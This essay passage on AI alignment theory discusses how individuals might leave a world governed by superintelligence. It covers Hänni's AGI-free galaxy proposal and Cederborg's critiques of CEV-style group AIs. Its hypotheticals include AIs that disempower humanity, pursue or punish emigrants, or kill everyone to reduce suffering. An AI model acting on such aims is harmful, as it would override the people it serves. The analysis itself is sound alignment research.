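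Lister argues that the old state has a duty to readmit dissenters because they are still its citizens. That duty might not cover a child born after the secession, who may never have been a citizen of the old state. The old state could give every child of the new state her own right of option when she grows up. The new state would owe her enough schooling to use that right, and it could not punish her family if she left. The same terms would matter for people who left a superintelligence's jurisdiction to live without advanced AI, since their children might want the medicine their parents had given up.

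The two states would be wise to agree on all this before the secession, while the old one can still insist on it. Otherwise a child who wanted to leave might have to depend on the government she was trying to get away from.

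## A proposal to let each person leave a world run by superintelligence

If only the group has the right to leave, its members can end up trapped in it after it secedes. Other designs give each person the right to leave and treat communities as places they can go. The alignment researcher Kaarel Hänni has proposed such a design for people who don't want to live under a superintelligence at all.

### Nozick's framework and Alexander's Archipelago

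In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick asks the reader to imagine creating any world she likes, along with its inhabitants. The inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who dislikes her world can create another and move there. If she designs a world in which everyone else serves her, they will leave. A world is stable only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would rather live in. Nozick calls a world that stops people from leaving an "east-berlin".

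Real people can't create their neighbours, so Nozick's practical version is a society of many communities that people may found, join and leave. A community may impose strict rules on its members, including some that would be unjust if a state imposed them on a whole country. A central authority settles disputes between communities and makes sure each lets its members leave. Nozick argues that this framework is the minimal state he defends earlier in the book, where a protection agency has to deal with independents, individuals who haven't joined it.

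The blogger Scott Alexander tells a similar story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a free ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends for a self-sustaining colony. Conservative Christians start one community and radical capitalists another. A shared government, UniGov, stops the communities from invading one another, harming one another with pollution, or broadcasting media to communities that don't want it.

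Founding a community takes a group, but one person can leave alone. If a girl in the Christian community turns out to be an atheist and a lesbian, she can walk into a UniGov embassy, ask for a free ticket and fly out the next day. If anyone tries to stop her, UniGov destroys the city. Every child must take a UniGov class about the other communities and how to reach them. UniGov's capital admits anyone who wants to live there, so everyone who leaves has somewhere to go, which the human right to emigrate doesn't guarantee.

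Alexander also suggests a tax to address the brain drain. Parents might move to a community with high taxes and good schools, then leave once their children had grown up. UniGov could charge such people extra tax in their new homes. Alexander would have UniGov keep the money, because the girl who fled the Christian community shouldn't have to subsidise it.

The blog Survey & Range treats both designs, along with Kukathas's archipelago, as versions of one model in which citizens must have a right to exit. Nozick and Alexander secure that right by putting a strong authority above the communities. A commenter on *Why I think Archipelago is the worst post on Slate Star* compares Alexander's plan to California or Texas leaving the United States, but an independent Texas would have no UniGov above it to guarantee that unhappy Texans could leave. In both designs, the authority that protects people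 who leave a community continues to govern them wherever they go.

### A galaxy without advanced AI

A superintelligence could easily do UniGov's job, but someone who objected to living under AI could then choose anything except a life outside its rule. Hänni's *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* is about people with that objection. "Fooming" is slang for an AI rapidly making itself more intelligent, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do any kind of thinking people can. Hänni posted the note on the forum LessWrong as "kh" in 2025 or early 2026. AFFINE, a seminar on aligning superintelligence, lists Hänni among its mentors.

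Hänni expects a self-improving AI to leave humanity extinct or powerless, and would rather ban it. Hänni's note addresses people who disagree, especially those who would happily let Anthropic's model Claude improve itself and then rule forever. If they go ahead, Hänni wants them to ensure that every human now alive can choose to live without AGI.

The AI would set aside a galaxy and permanently forbid AGI there, except for an AI that does the minimum needed to enforce the ban. Nothing in the rest of the universe could affect the galaxy, and its inhabitants probably couldn't see what was happening elsewhere. A person who chose to go would wake up on a planet as similar as possible to Earth before AGI. Since many people would have stayed behind, the AI would have to find a way to keep familiar institutions working without them.

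The expansion of space could keep the galaxy isolated, because distant galaxies move apart until light from one can no longer reach another. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) examines how such causal limits restrict what a civilisation can ever observe or affect. Hänni suggests choosing a galaxy so remote that no outside activity would ever be visible from it. The emigrants might have to spend a very long time frozen before waking there.

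Nobody in the rest of the universe would intervene if they became fascists, ran a vast system of torture or were about to kill themselves with engineered pathogens. The ban would protect them only from AI. Unlike UniGov, which would burn a city to free one girl, the AI guarding this galaxy would let a dictator imprison everyone in it.

Hänni also says that the AI must not manipulate anyone, and that people should have as little contact as possible with existing AGI before they decide whether to leave. If an AI had already manipulated someone, it should undo the effects as far as it could. Ideally, it would put the choice to the person as she was before AGI existed.

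This is almost the opposite of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more. A person from before AGI would be free of its influence, but she would know much less about what she was giving up. Suppose she has a cancer that only the superintelligence can cure. If it tells her so, it influences her decision, and if it doesn't, she may choose the galaxy without knowing that she is giving up the cure. Telling her a relevant fact is surely compatible with Hänni's ban on manipulation, but someone would have to decide which facts were relevant, and the superintelligence would know far more of them than anyone else.

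### Why Hänni asks for something unlikely

Hänni sees an under 1% chance that each living person will ever control a substantial share of the universe's resources, and agrees with critics that builders who tried to preserve the AI-free option would probably fail. If they succeeded, people would probably also have better options than that one. The note therefore serves mainly as a test for anyone who wants to build the AI, rather than as a plan for people who want to leave.

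The test involves a concrete task, keeping one galaxy free of interference. A model would have to honor a precise promise for trillions of years, through changes that nobody can foresee. Hänni hopes that people who think about this will see how much they are assuming if a model seems safe enough to put in charge because it behaves well in familiar situations and writes thoughtful essays on ethics.

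Someone might object that keeping everyone else out of the galaxy would require too many resources, or that the AIs enforcing the ban would develop interests of their own and take most of the galaxy's resources. Hänni replies that a person who believes either of these things has little reason to expect the self-improving AI to turn out well. This is a good reply to an optimist, but it doesn't reassure someone who already doubts the AI and wants to know whether she could get away from it.

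Hänni's other reasons concern what people owe one another. Hänni rejects the view that it would be fine to replace humanity with more intelligent or happier beings, and thinks that whoever ends the era of human life on Earth should let each person continue her own life. In a comment posted as Kaarel, Hänni argues that an AI needs a specific commitment to existing humans, because general kindness could turn into a kind of utilitarianism that would lead the AI to use their atoms for something else. An AI that only wanted as much happiness as possible might fill the reserved galaxy with happier people, but one that had promised the galaxy to the emigrants would have a reason to leave it alone.

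### Shorter bans, copies and other variants

The ban could last for 100 or 1,000 years instead of forever. Hänni sees two advantages. People might want AI later, once they had thought about it for longer and become better at making such decisions. The ban would also be easier to define, because the definition would only have to make sense for a few centuries of technological change. But when the ban ended, a small group could build an AGI that affected everyone in the galaxy, and people who still didn't want one would need somewhere else to go.

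Another variant copies the emigrant. One copy moves to the galaxy and the other stays, so emigrating doesn't require giving up life in the AI's world. If a mother emigrated this way, her daughter would still have a mother, but the copy who left would wake up without her daughter and with no way back. The mother could expect to have both lives before the copying, but each copy would have only one afterwards.

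People could also choose among many galaxies with different rules. Hänni suggests that each person might at least design the starting conditions of one galaxy and invite friends and strangers to send copies of themselves there. This comes close to Nozick's thought experiment, except that the designer can only invite people who already exist. They can decline, but they can't leave after accepting if the galaxies are sealed off from one another.

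In other variants, the AI provides some services. It might give the emigrants a starting supply of new technologies and textbooks, prevent deaths that people don't want, or revive the dead in a separate place. It might also guard a democratic constitution, though Hänni asks what the AI should do if people wanted to change it. Each service would make life in the galaxy safer, but Hänni worries that each would also change human life a great deal, and thinks each should come only after careful thought.

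### How many people it takes to claim a galaxy

In the main proposal, the AI reserves one galaxy for all who want to leave, with no minimum number of people. Hänni also argues that a successful superintelligence would have to offer people something like this anyway. Hänni would call the outcome a massive failure unless each person alive got at least a thousandth of an equal share of all accessible resources. If people could use their shares as they liked, a large enough group could combine them to claim an AI-free galaxy of its own.

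Let *N* be the number of people alive and *G* the number of galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach. Each person's guaranteed share is 1/(1000*N*) of the total, or *G*/(1000*N*) galaxies. A group of *k* people can claim a whole galaxy if *k* times that share is at least one, which means that

*k* ≥ 1000*N*/*G*.

Hänni assumes roughly ten reachable galaxies per person. Each guaranteed share is then a hundredth of a galaxy, so 100 people are enough.

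Ord puts *G* at about 20 billion. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on humanity's prospects under superintelligence, uses about 4 billion, from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. With a world population of 8.2 billion, the threshold changes as follows.

| Estimate | Reachable galaxies | Galaxies per person | People needed to claim one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni | 82 billion | 10 | 100 |
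| Ord | 20 billion | 2.4 | 410 |
| *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* | 4 billion | 0.5 | 2,050 |

The lowest estimate also rules out letting everyone design their own galaxy. There would be fewer than half as many galaxies as designers, so people would have to share.

The threshold therefore depends on astronomy and Hänni's choice of a thousandth, not on what makes a group a people or enables it to govern itself. If Hänni had guaranteed a hundredth of an equal share, ten people could have claimed a galaxy, and with a tenth, one person could have claimed one alone.

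Even under the smaller guarantee, a lone person would have plenty of room, since a hundredth of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is a billion stars. She would need partners only because Hänni counts in whole galaxies, which are easier to isolate than parts of one. But a single galaxy may not be isolated enough. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that gravity holds galaxies together in clusters, which the expansion of the universe doesn't pull apart. Emigrants who relied on expansion to isolate them would need either a galaxy outside any cluster or a whole cluster. On Hänni's figures, 5,000 people would have to pool their shares to get a cluster of 50 galaxies.

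Running a society may take even more people. Angell and Huseby's Amazonia also had 100 citizens, but its citizens could fly to foreign hospitals. A hundred people in a sealed galaxy might include one surgeon and nobody who could make an anaesthetic. They could ask for robots and automated factories that fell short of AGI, or for some of the services in Hänni's variants. Otherwise they would do better to join the galaxy that the main proposal reserves for everyone.

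People who leave would take very little. Angell and Huseby would let secessionists take up to an equal share per person, which for 100 people would be 1,000 galaxies on Hänni's figures, while the guarantee would give them one galaxy. Even if every living person claimed her guaranteed share, they would use only a thousandth of all accessible resources. The main proposal, with a single galaxy for all the emigrants, would use about one part in 82 billion of those resources.

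A superintelligence might not let people leave even if doing so took only a small share of its resources. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* repeats Yudkowsky's analogy that leaving enough sunlight for the Earth might take no larger a share of a superintelligence's resources than a few dollars would of a billionaire's wealth, but most people can't get a billionaire to give them a few dollars. The essay's author answers that billionaires couldn't afford to help everyone with a similar claim, whereas there is only one humanity to preserve. That answer works less well for individual exit, because a superintelligence might care enough to preserve humanity somewhere without caring where each person wanted to live.

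### The ban's enforcer

An emigrant to the galaxy would escape nearly all of the superintelligence's rules. She could vote, work, marry and make mistakes without its involvement. But the ban on AGI would still apply to her, and she could not repeal it even if all her neighbours wanted to.

Hänni acknowledges that the AI enforcing the ban would probably have to stay more capable than the galaxy's inhabitants forever. "AGI-free" therefore means that AI takes no part in human life beyond enforcement. The enforcer might well be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, since nobody in the galaxy could challenge it, though it would enforce only one rule.

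The AI enforcing the ban would have to make many delicate decisions about how to interpret it. Suppose a doctor implants a chip to restore a stroke patient's memory. Her other patients ask for similar chips, and over several generations the chips come to do more of people's thinking than their brains do. Hänni isn't sure whether the ban should allow this, or whether it should let people make computer copies of their minds. Hänni would like humans to be able to become vastly more intelligent, slowly and carefully, but finds it hard to write a ban in advance that permits this.

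Those decisions would give it considerable power over the galaxy's future. It would decide which kinds of medicine and computing were legal, and nobody could appeal. It would presumably also have to watch for secret AGI projects, which might mean inspecting every large computer. A person who left because she objected to the AI's kind of government might find this acceptable, but leaving would not help someone who objected to any machine having authority over her.

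*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* holds that nobody could avoid this. It assumes that if humanity has a future, it will live within superintelligent governance, whether AIs seize power or humans succeed in aligning them. The essay doesn't regard this as necessarily oppressive, and compares it to physics, whose laws people obey in every detail without losing their will. But unlike gravity, Hänni's enforcer has to decide what the rule means each time someone invents a new implant, so the comparison suits it less well than it would suit an AI that enforced one fixed rule in the same way everywhere.

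### Other people's decisions

Each person decides whether to go to the galaxy, but she can't decide what kind of society she will find there. Everyone who arrives has rejected AGI, but they may agree on little else. Some might want a liberal democracy and others a theocracy. Hänni wants the planet to start with institutions close to existing ones, which the inhabitants would then be free to change. If most of them voted for theocracy, a liberal emigrant would be in the same position as a loyalist after a secession, with no old state to return to.

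Hänni's variant with many galaxies would reduce this risk by letting an emigrant choose one whose founding rules she liked. Some risk would remain, because no AI would enforce those rules unless the emigrants had asked it to. Strict communities are tolerable in Alexander's design because their members can leave, a protection that a sealed galaxy takes away.

Emigrants could recreate some of that protection. A galaxy has room for an enormous number of separate settlements, and people could agree from the start that anyone may move between them. But for a long time they would probably have only one planet, and they would have to enforce the agreement with ordinary human institutions. A government that wanted to keep its citizens could break it, as East Germany's did.

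The emigrant may also be unable to return if she changes her mind, since nobody could come back from a galaxy that the expansion of space had carried out of reach. If she found after a year that she missed her sister, she would regret her choice too late to undo it, like the hermit who gives up medical care and then gets appendicitis. A trial period before the galaxy became unreachable would help. It would conflict somewhat with Hänni's wish to protect emigrants from outside influence, but trapping them after one decision would conflict more with the idea of a right to leave.

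Hänni offers the choice only to humans alive now, so later generations would never have made it. A child born in the AI-free galaxy could not leave. She also could not get the schooling about alternatives that Alexander requires, because nobody there would know what had happened to the rest of the universe. In the variant where the AI revives the dead elsewhere, she could leave, but only after she died. Children born under the superintelligence who later wanted an AI-free life might find the galaxy already out of reach.

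In response, the people who want advanced AI could move instead, taking it to another galaxy and leaving the Earth as it was. This would fit better with Stilz's right of occupancy, since people who never asked for a superintelligence could keep their homes. It would also protect their children from losing the Earth. But it assumes that the builders would leave before their AI had transformed the planet, and they would have little reason to leave if they expected the AI to turn out well.

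### Whether humanity would break apart

A commenter on Hänni's note imagines humanity splitting into a million or a billion galaxies, according to exactly how much AI each person wants. The commenter thinks this would destroy the unity of humanity, which they consider valuable in itself.

The objection applies mainly to the variant with many galaxies. The main proposal has only two destinations, so people who prefer life without AGI have to live together. But even one departure on that scale would be more final than any secession on Earth, because the two parts of humanity would never meet again. Quebecers and Ontarians would still trade and visit one another after a split.

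Hänni expects people to move together because life is better with others around, and because thinking and valuing probably depend on other people. *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* relied on a similar preference to keep its communities from dissolving into single households. In *kh's shortform*, a collection of notes, Hänni writes that if a person spent a million years thinking by herself, the world others had built in the meantime would probably seem rather empty to her. If several copies of her did this separately, they would eventually find one another silly. Hänni concludes that "we probably should grow up together".

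This explains why few people would want a galaxy to themselves, but it also makes the commenter's worry more serious. If individuals who develop apart come to find each other's lives meaningless, then the populations of separate galaxies will too. After a million years, the two parts of humanity might have no more in common than two species.

Because people want company, each person's choice depends on what others choose. Someone might want to go if ten million others went, but dread arriving with only fifty. If the AI asked everyone for a yes or no, she might decline, and so might millions of others in the same position. It could instead ask each person how many others would have to go before they would join.

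Suppose that 100 people would leave in any case, another 200 would leave only in a group of at least 300, and a further 500 would leave only in a group of at least 1,000. The first 300 can leave together. The other 500 stay, because even with them the group would number only 800. If people had been asked a plain yes-or-no question, only the 100 who didn't mind going alone might have left. When everyone is at least as happy with more company, as in this example, there is always a single largest group whose members are all willing to go. This might not be true if some people wanted to avoid others.

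Unlike in a referendum on secession, no one in this procedure is outvoted. The 300 take no one who wants to stay, and the people who remain keep their homes and their government. They may still lose friends and relatives, but that can happen whenever someone emigrates.

### Leaving without going so far

Some people would accept less isolation. The commenter who worried about unity wants a buffer that spares people from having to interact with AI while they still live among other humans. Alexander's rule against unwanted broadcasts is one way this might work. A town could refuse all contact with AI, but its residents could still visit relatives elsewhere, and anyone who grew tired of the town could leave the same day. The superintelligence would still have jurisdiction over the town, so residents would be opting out of only some of its influence.

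There are other proposals for leaving a state without moving. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025) describes communities organised through blockchains, which are shared digital records that many computers keep without a central operator. A member whose values no longer matched her community's could join another or help found a new one. Neighbours could belong to different communities, so she wouldn't have to move house.

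The book says that leaving would have costs, and doesn't settle whether it should. It raises the questions of whether a retired member could leave without financial ruin, and whether her community could withhold what she was relying on in retirement or stop her from taking her assets. It suggests that letting people leave with their assets might cause problems in some communities. It also notes that some people were born into their community and never chose it. The Hutterites had much the same difficulties, and a digital ledger doesn't solve them. It can record who owns a pension, but people still have to decide whether a member who leaves may keep it.

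Hänni's guaranteed share would settle part of this in advance. It belongs to the person from the start, so she doesn't have to ask her group for anything when she leaves. The same idea could work on Earth with much smaller amounts, if a superintelligence gave each person a share of land or income that she could take to any community willing to accept her. She would then depend less on her old community's goodwill, though she would need the superintelligence to keep honouring the share.

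## Individual protection under an AI that serves a group

A superintelligence would let people leave, or honour its promise of a share of land, only if its goal gave it a reason to. Yudkowsky and others have proposed basing that goal on what people in general want. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) argues that an AI with such a goal would endanger each of those people. He calls it a group AI, a term that covers every version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would do what humanity would want with more knowledge. A second post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (Cederborg 2025), argues that several designs share one fault.

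Both posts assume that the AI knows exactly what each person wants and pursues exactly the goal its builders intended, so any harm comes from the goal itself.

### Narrow majorities and single-minded voters

Suppose the AI follows the Condorcet criterion, a standard principle of voting theory, and so chooses any option that would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Suppose also that 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the other 49% suffered as much as possible. That option beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so the AI has to choose it, even though the minority cares far more about the outcome.

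Cederborg explains that the criterion seems harmless in ordinary politics because a minority of 49% can fight back, and a majority that barely wants to persecute them won't risk a civil war over it. Nobody could fight back against a superintelligence, so the majority would risk nothing. He doesn't predict that such a majority will form, but the criterion wouldn't restrain one that did.

The AI could take account of how strongly people feel. One method gives each person a utility function, which is a score for every possible outcome, rescales the scores so that everyone's have the same variance, and picks the outcome with the highest total. Cederborg's objection is a man called Bob, who gives the top score to exactly one outcome and the bottom score to all the others. If there are *K* outcomes, rescaling to a variance of one puts Bob's favourite about √*K* above everything else. For someone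 who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half, the gap between good and bad is only 2. So if *N* such people all dislike Bob's favourite, he still wins whenever

√*K* > 2*N*.

With 8.2 billion people, *K* must exceed about 2.7 × 10²⁰. The outcomes in Cederborg's example are designs for a successor AI, some of which differ only in how many votes they give each person, from 0 to 10²⁰. Varying just two people's votes produces 10⁴⁰ designs. One person like Bob would be enough, though hardly anyone resembles him.

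### A parliament that rewards threats

The parliamentary version of CEV was supposed to protect minorities. In 2009, Bostrom had suggested a parliament for a single person unsure which moral theory is right, with delegates for each theory. Yudkowsky adapted it to settle disagreements between people. Each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do. They must bargain as if a randomly drawn ballot would decide, although the AI actually counts the votes in the normal way. Each delegate therefore expects that if bargaining breaks down, any one person has some chance of dictating the result, which is called the random-dictator baseline.

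The baseline solves the first problem. A 51% majority with only a weak desire to hurt the rest would back down at once, because it would otherwise face a 49% chance of getting whatever the minority wanted. Arbital gives the hopeful example of animal-rights activists. Few people would gain much from hurting animals after a superintelligence arrived, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent that harm.

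The same rule gives power to people who strongly want to do harm. A reviewer of the 2023 post suggested illustrating this with five people, some cake and some spanking. Suppose there are five cakes. Four of the people would share them equally, and each of the four thinks a spanking is ten times as bad as a cake is good. The fifth would most like to spank the others, but would settle for all the cake. If a random draw decided, each of the four would have an 80% chance of one cake and a 20% chance of a spanking and no cake, which is worth

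0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 cakes.

They do better by letting him have all five cakes. If he had been harmless, he would have got one.

In Cederborg's own, much worse example, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the greatest suffering an AI can devise. Their delegates will vote for that suffering unless the heretics' delegates agree to a lesser but near-certain punishment for all heretics. The heretics' delegates agree because the alternative is a small chance of something far worse. The lesser punishment can itself be horrific, as long as the AI can think of something even worse.

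Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He imagines that 1% of people genuinely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If a fraction *p* of people want a hell that is *h* times as bad as heaven is good, everyone else's prospects without a deal are worth

(1 − *p*) − *ph*.

With Yudkowsky's numbers this comes to −0.01, slightly worse than nothing, so the 99% would give up the entire future to avoid the draw. If the hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the figure would be about −99, and they would accept an outcome 99 times as bad as heaven is good to avoid the draw.

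Yudkowsky called this more than enough reason not to use the baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV. Unlike Cederborg, he did not conclude that doing what humanity wants is the wrong goal.

A commenter on the 2023 post doubted that the problem would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and perhaps nobody would still be one after learning more and thinking for longer. But rarity helps only if there is a limit to how bad the threat can be, because a group a tenth the size has the same bargaining power if the hell it threatens is ten times worse. The commenter also suggested that future minds might be able to feel as much happiness as suffering, which would bring *h* down to about 1. That would largely remove the fanatics' advantage, but it is a large assumption. Cederborg replied that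 the parliament gives most influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whether or not that person is religious.

Dropping the random draw takes this power away from the fanatics, but it also removes the minority's protection, so a narrow majority could again do anything it liked.

### Changes that are bad for nobody

Another proposed repair keeps the random draw but lets the delegates consider only Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off than if there were no superintelligence. This would rule out torturing heretics, but Cederborg objects that it would rule out everything else too. In a population of billions, anything the AI does, including nothing, will be worse for someone, so the delegates would have no options.

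A commenter replied with an example in which nine heretics want cake and no torture, while one fanatic wants cake for himself and wants the heretics to get torture and no cake. An AI that can make twenty cakes could give each heretic one and the fanatic eleven. If the fanatic minds each heretic's cake as much as he values one of his own, he still comes out two cakes ahead, and everybody is better off.

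This works if the fanatic will trade. Cederborg replied with the example of another man called Bob, who thinks a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics and is unethical if it doesn't. Bob would rather have no superintelligence than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, and no amount of cake would change his mind. One Bob and one heretic who objects to punishment are enough to rule out every option. The commenter came to agree, and suggested comparing each option with an AI that exists but does nothing, so that Bob couldn't object to the AI's existence alone. Cederborg then imagined a second Bob, who doesn't regard an inactive AI as an agent and so objects only once it acts.

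The conflict can arise without hatred. In a later example, Intef and Ahmose both follow ancient Egyptian religion and think that an AI that can restore a temple must do so. Builders once used the stones of an older temple to build a newer one, which is now also a ruin. Intef wants the stones back in the older temple, and Ahmose wants them in the newer one. If each would rather have no AI than one that gets this wrong, they too can block everything.

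The argument is correct if anything a person dislikes counts as making her worse off. Economists don't usually define "worse off" this broadly. Cederborg imagines an economist who calls a policy a Pareto improvement even though it makes life better for people whom someone wants to see in hell. The economist would say that economic policy needn't satisfy such wishes. An AI's designers could say the same, but they would then have to decide which wishes about other people to ignore.

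### A say over wishes about oneself

Cederborg proposes that the AI take account of a wish about a person, say Steve, only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of its being counted. The same rule applies to everyone.

The fanatics' delegates can then no longer threaten heretics with torture, since the AI would ignore any vote for it. In the cake example, the fifth person loses his threat and gets one cake like everyone else. The rule would also stop the AI from indulging the 51% who want the others to suffer. It does less against greed. If the 51% want all the land, their wish is about land rather than about the 49%, who could starve even though nobody wished them harm. Cederborg says that giving people a say over wishes about themselves is necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

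Cederborg also argues that no AI that serves a group can give each person a say over wishes about them. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it. Everyone else wants him to stop liking it, and the AI could change him without side effects. They disagree about nothing else, and nobody has any view about autonomy or about obeying the group. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him a say over wishes about him will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that builders have to choose between the two.

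The example depends on nobody caring about autonomy. Most real people care about it, so a group AI might well leave Dave alone because the group wanted it to. But Dave would then have only a permission to crack his knuckles, not a claim-right, since he would be safe only as long as other people wanted him left alone.

A group can want something terrible for its own members. Cederborg compares the group to a man who wants to upload his mind to a computer, and who may be content for every cell in his body to die. Nobody would take this as proof that we had misunderstood him. Moreover, a group of people who disagree has no single will until someone chooses a rule for combining what its members want, and different rules give different results. If the result is terrible for Steve, we therefore can't say that it misrepresents what humanity really wants.

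### Why moving away may not help

Leaving might not protect Steve from this. A state's authority over an emigrant mostly ends at the border, but the wish that heretics suffer applies to them wherever they live. If an AI adopts that wish, it has a reason to pursue heretics after they leave.

In a comment on the 2023 post, Cederborg compares two dangerous AIs. The first aims to fill the universe with some pointless arrangement of molecules. It might leave the solar system alone if people could offer it more material elsewhere, because it is indifferent to what happens to them. The second aims only to reduce suffering. It would refuse the same offer and kill everyone, since people left alone would go on suffering. An AI with aims concerning people might therefore be less likely to let them go than an indifferent one, even if those aims sound kind.

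Steve would still be physically safe in Hänni's remote galaxy, which is too far away for any outside AI to reach. But an AI that wanted to punish him would have no reason to let him get there. It could also hurt the people he left behind. Cederborg stresses that his argument doesn't assume Steve is selfish, because a clever AI could attack whatever Steve cares about.

Another commenter suggested letting people erase all memory of themselves from other people's minds, so that nobody could form wishes about them. Cederborg replied that this wouldn't help, because the fanatics want all heretics punished, including ones they have never heard of. The commenter also proposed that nobody should be put in an outcome without their consent, and that suicide should always be allowed. This resembles a right of exit, but it gives a person little protection if death is the only alternative.

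A reply to the 2025 post questioned whether anyone will build a group AI, since developers are mostly trying to make AIs that follow instructions and would rather serve their own goals than everyone's. Cederborg answered that a group AI might still come later, for instance if a coalition of governments took control of an instruction-following AI and used it to build one. Someone who wanted to leave would not obviously be safer under an instruction-following AI, since the people instructing it could tell it to bring her back.

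### Deciding which wishes are about Steve

The rule needs a way to tell which wishes are about Steve, and Bob's wish again makes this difficult. Bob wants an ethical AI, and by his standards an ethical AI punishes heretics. He can state this wish without mentioning Steve. If a wish is about Steve only when it names or describes him, Bob's wish counts in full and the rule doesn't protect Steve from it.

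The AI could instead treat a wish as being about Steve if fulfilling it would affect him. This test covers Bob's wish, but it also covers nearly everything people want from the world they share. A neighbour's wish to build a dam would be about everyone downstream, and a town's wish for a railway would be about everyone who could hear the trains. If each of these people could make the AI disregard such wishes, it could do almost as little as under the Pareto repair.

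A workable rule would have to fall between these readings. It could cover Steve's body, mind and home, for example, and leave rivers and railways to ordinary collective decisions. Cederborg accepts that many cases will be unclear, and uses the idea mainly to reject designs that clearly give people no such say. The idea works well enough for that, but an AI couldn't use it to decide between Intef and Ahmose, because neither man's wish is about a person and only one temple can have the stones.

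The exception for concern is risky too. An inquisitor may burn a heretic or his books, sincerely believing that this will save the heretic's soul. Better information might correct some of these beliefs, but it would not settle disagreements about what a good life is. The designers could say that only Steve's own idea of his well-being counts, but then the exception would add little to the requirement that he approve. They can't drop the exception, because babies and people in comas need others to care about them and can't approve of anything.

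Under Cederborg's rule, if a woman wants to leave and her neighbours, out of spite, want to make her stay, the AI ignores their wish. But if her parents want to make her stay because she has an illness that only the AI can cure, their wish comes from concern for her well-being, and it counts even though she doesn't approve. The rule therefore doesn't amount to a right of exit. It would come closer if concern could justify offering her help but not holding her back.

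### Sen's proof and the book nobody agrees on

Letting each person decide even a clear list of personal matters can conflict with what everyone wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He starts from the complaint that majority rule is illiberal. If you want pink walls, you should be able to have them even if most people would like your walls white.

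Sen's example has two people, often called Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but the thought of Prude having to read it would please him more.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
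| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The choice between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it is Prude's own business, so his preference decides, and "nobody" beats "Prude". The choice between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it is likewise Lewd's, so "Lewd" beats "nobody". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so if unanimous preferences count, "Prude" beats "Lewd". Every option loses to another, so society's preferences run in a cycle, as the essay on Econlib puts it.

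The problem extends beyond this book. Suppose one person has the final say between *a* and *b*, and another between *c* and *d*. The first ranks the options *d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, and the second ranks them *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. Then *a* beats *b* by the first person's right, *b* beats *c* unanimously, *c* beats *d* by the second person's right, and *d* beats *a* unanimously. Every option loses to another, so no rule can accept every possible set of preferences, always respect unanimity and give even two people one protected choice each.

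Cederborg's rule avoids the contradiction by ignoring some preferences. Lewd wants Prude to read the book, and Prude wants to keep it from Lewd, so each wish is about the other man. If the AI disregards both wishes, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both men would have preferred the reverse. Prude could try to get his wish counted by calling it concern for Lewd's morals, which is another reason to define that exception narrowly.

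Prude and Lewd could also make a deal, since the rule lets a wish count if the person it concerns approves. Prude might agree to read the book on condition that Lewd never does. Several of Sen's critics thought such contracts remove the paradox. But someone would have to make sure that Prude kept reading and that Lewd never borrowed a copy. A superintelligence that did this would be supervising the private choices the right was supposed to protect.

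Julian Blau showed in 1975 that Sen's conflict arises only if people have "nosy" preferences about one another's affairs. Relying on people not to have such preferences makes a person's freedom depend on her neighbours' tolerance. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) finds that Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom faces a version of the same paradox, and that restricting which preferences people may have does not easily resolve it. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has proved that individual rights can still conflict with unanimity even when each person describes the options in her own terms.

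The same conflict can arise over leaving. Suppose Ann wants to leave a superintelligence's jurisdiction and her brother Ben wants to stay. Ann thinks life under the AI is corrupting and cares even more about getting Ben out than about going herself. Ben thinks life without it is dangerous and cares even more about keeping Ann safe than about staying himself. If each decides alone, Ann leaves and Ben stays, but both would prefer that Ben left and Ann stayed. An AI that acted on every unanimous preference would therefore override what each of them wants for themselves.

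It seems better to overrule the unanimous wish here, unless Ann and Ben actually agree to swap. Each has to live the life in question, while the other only has to know about it. Cederborg's exception for concern would complicate this, because each worries about the other's welfare. Each person's own decision about where to live would have to override that exception.

Leaving can also make the rule easier to apply. While Ann and Ben share a town, the AI must decide whether her wish for a street without machines is about her own life or his. If she moves somewhere the AI does not govern, it no longer has to decide this, but only if it no longer has any aims concerning her.
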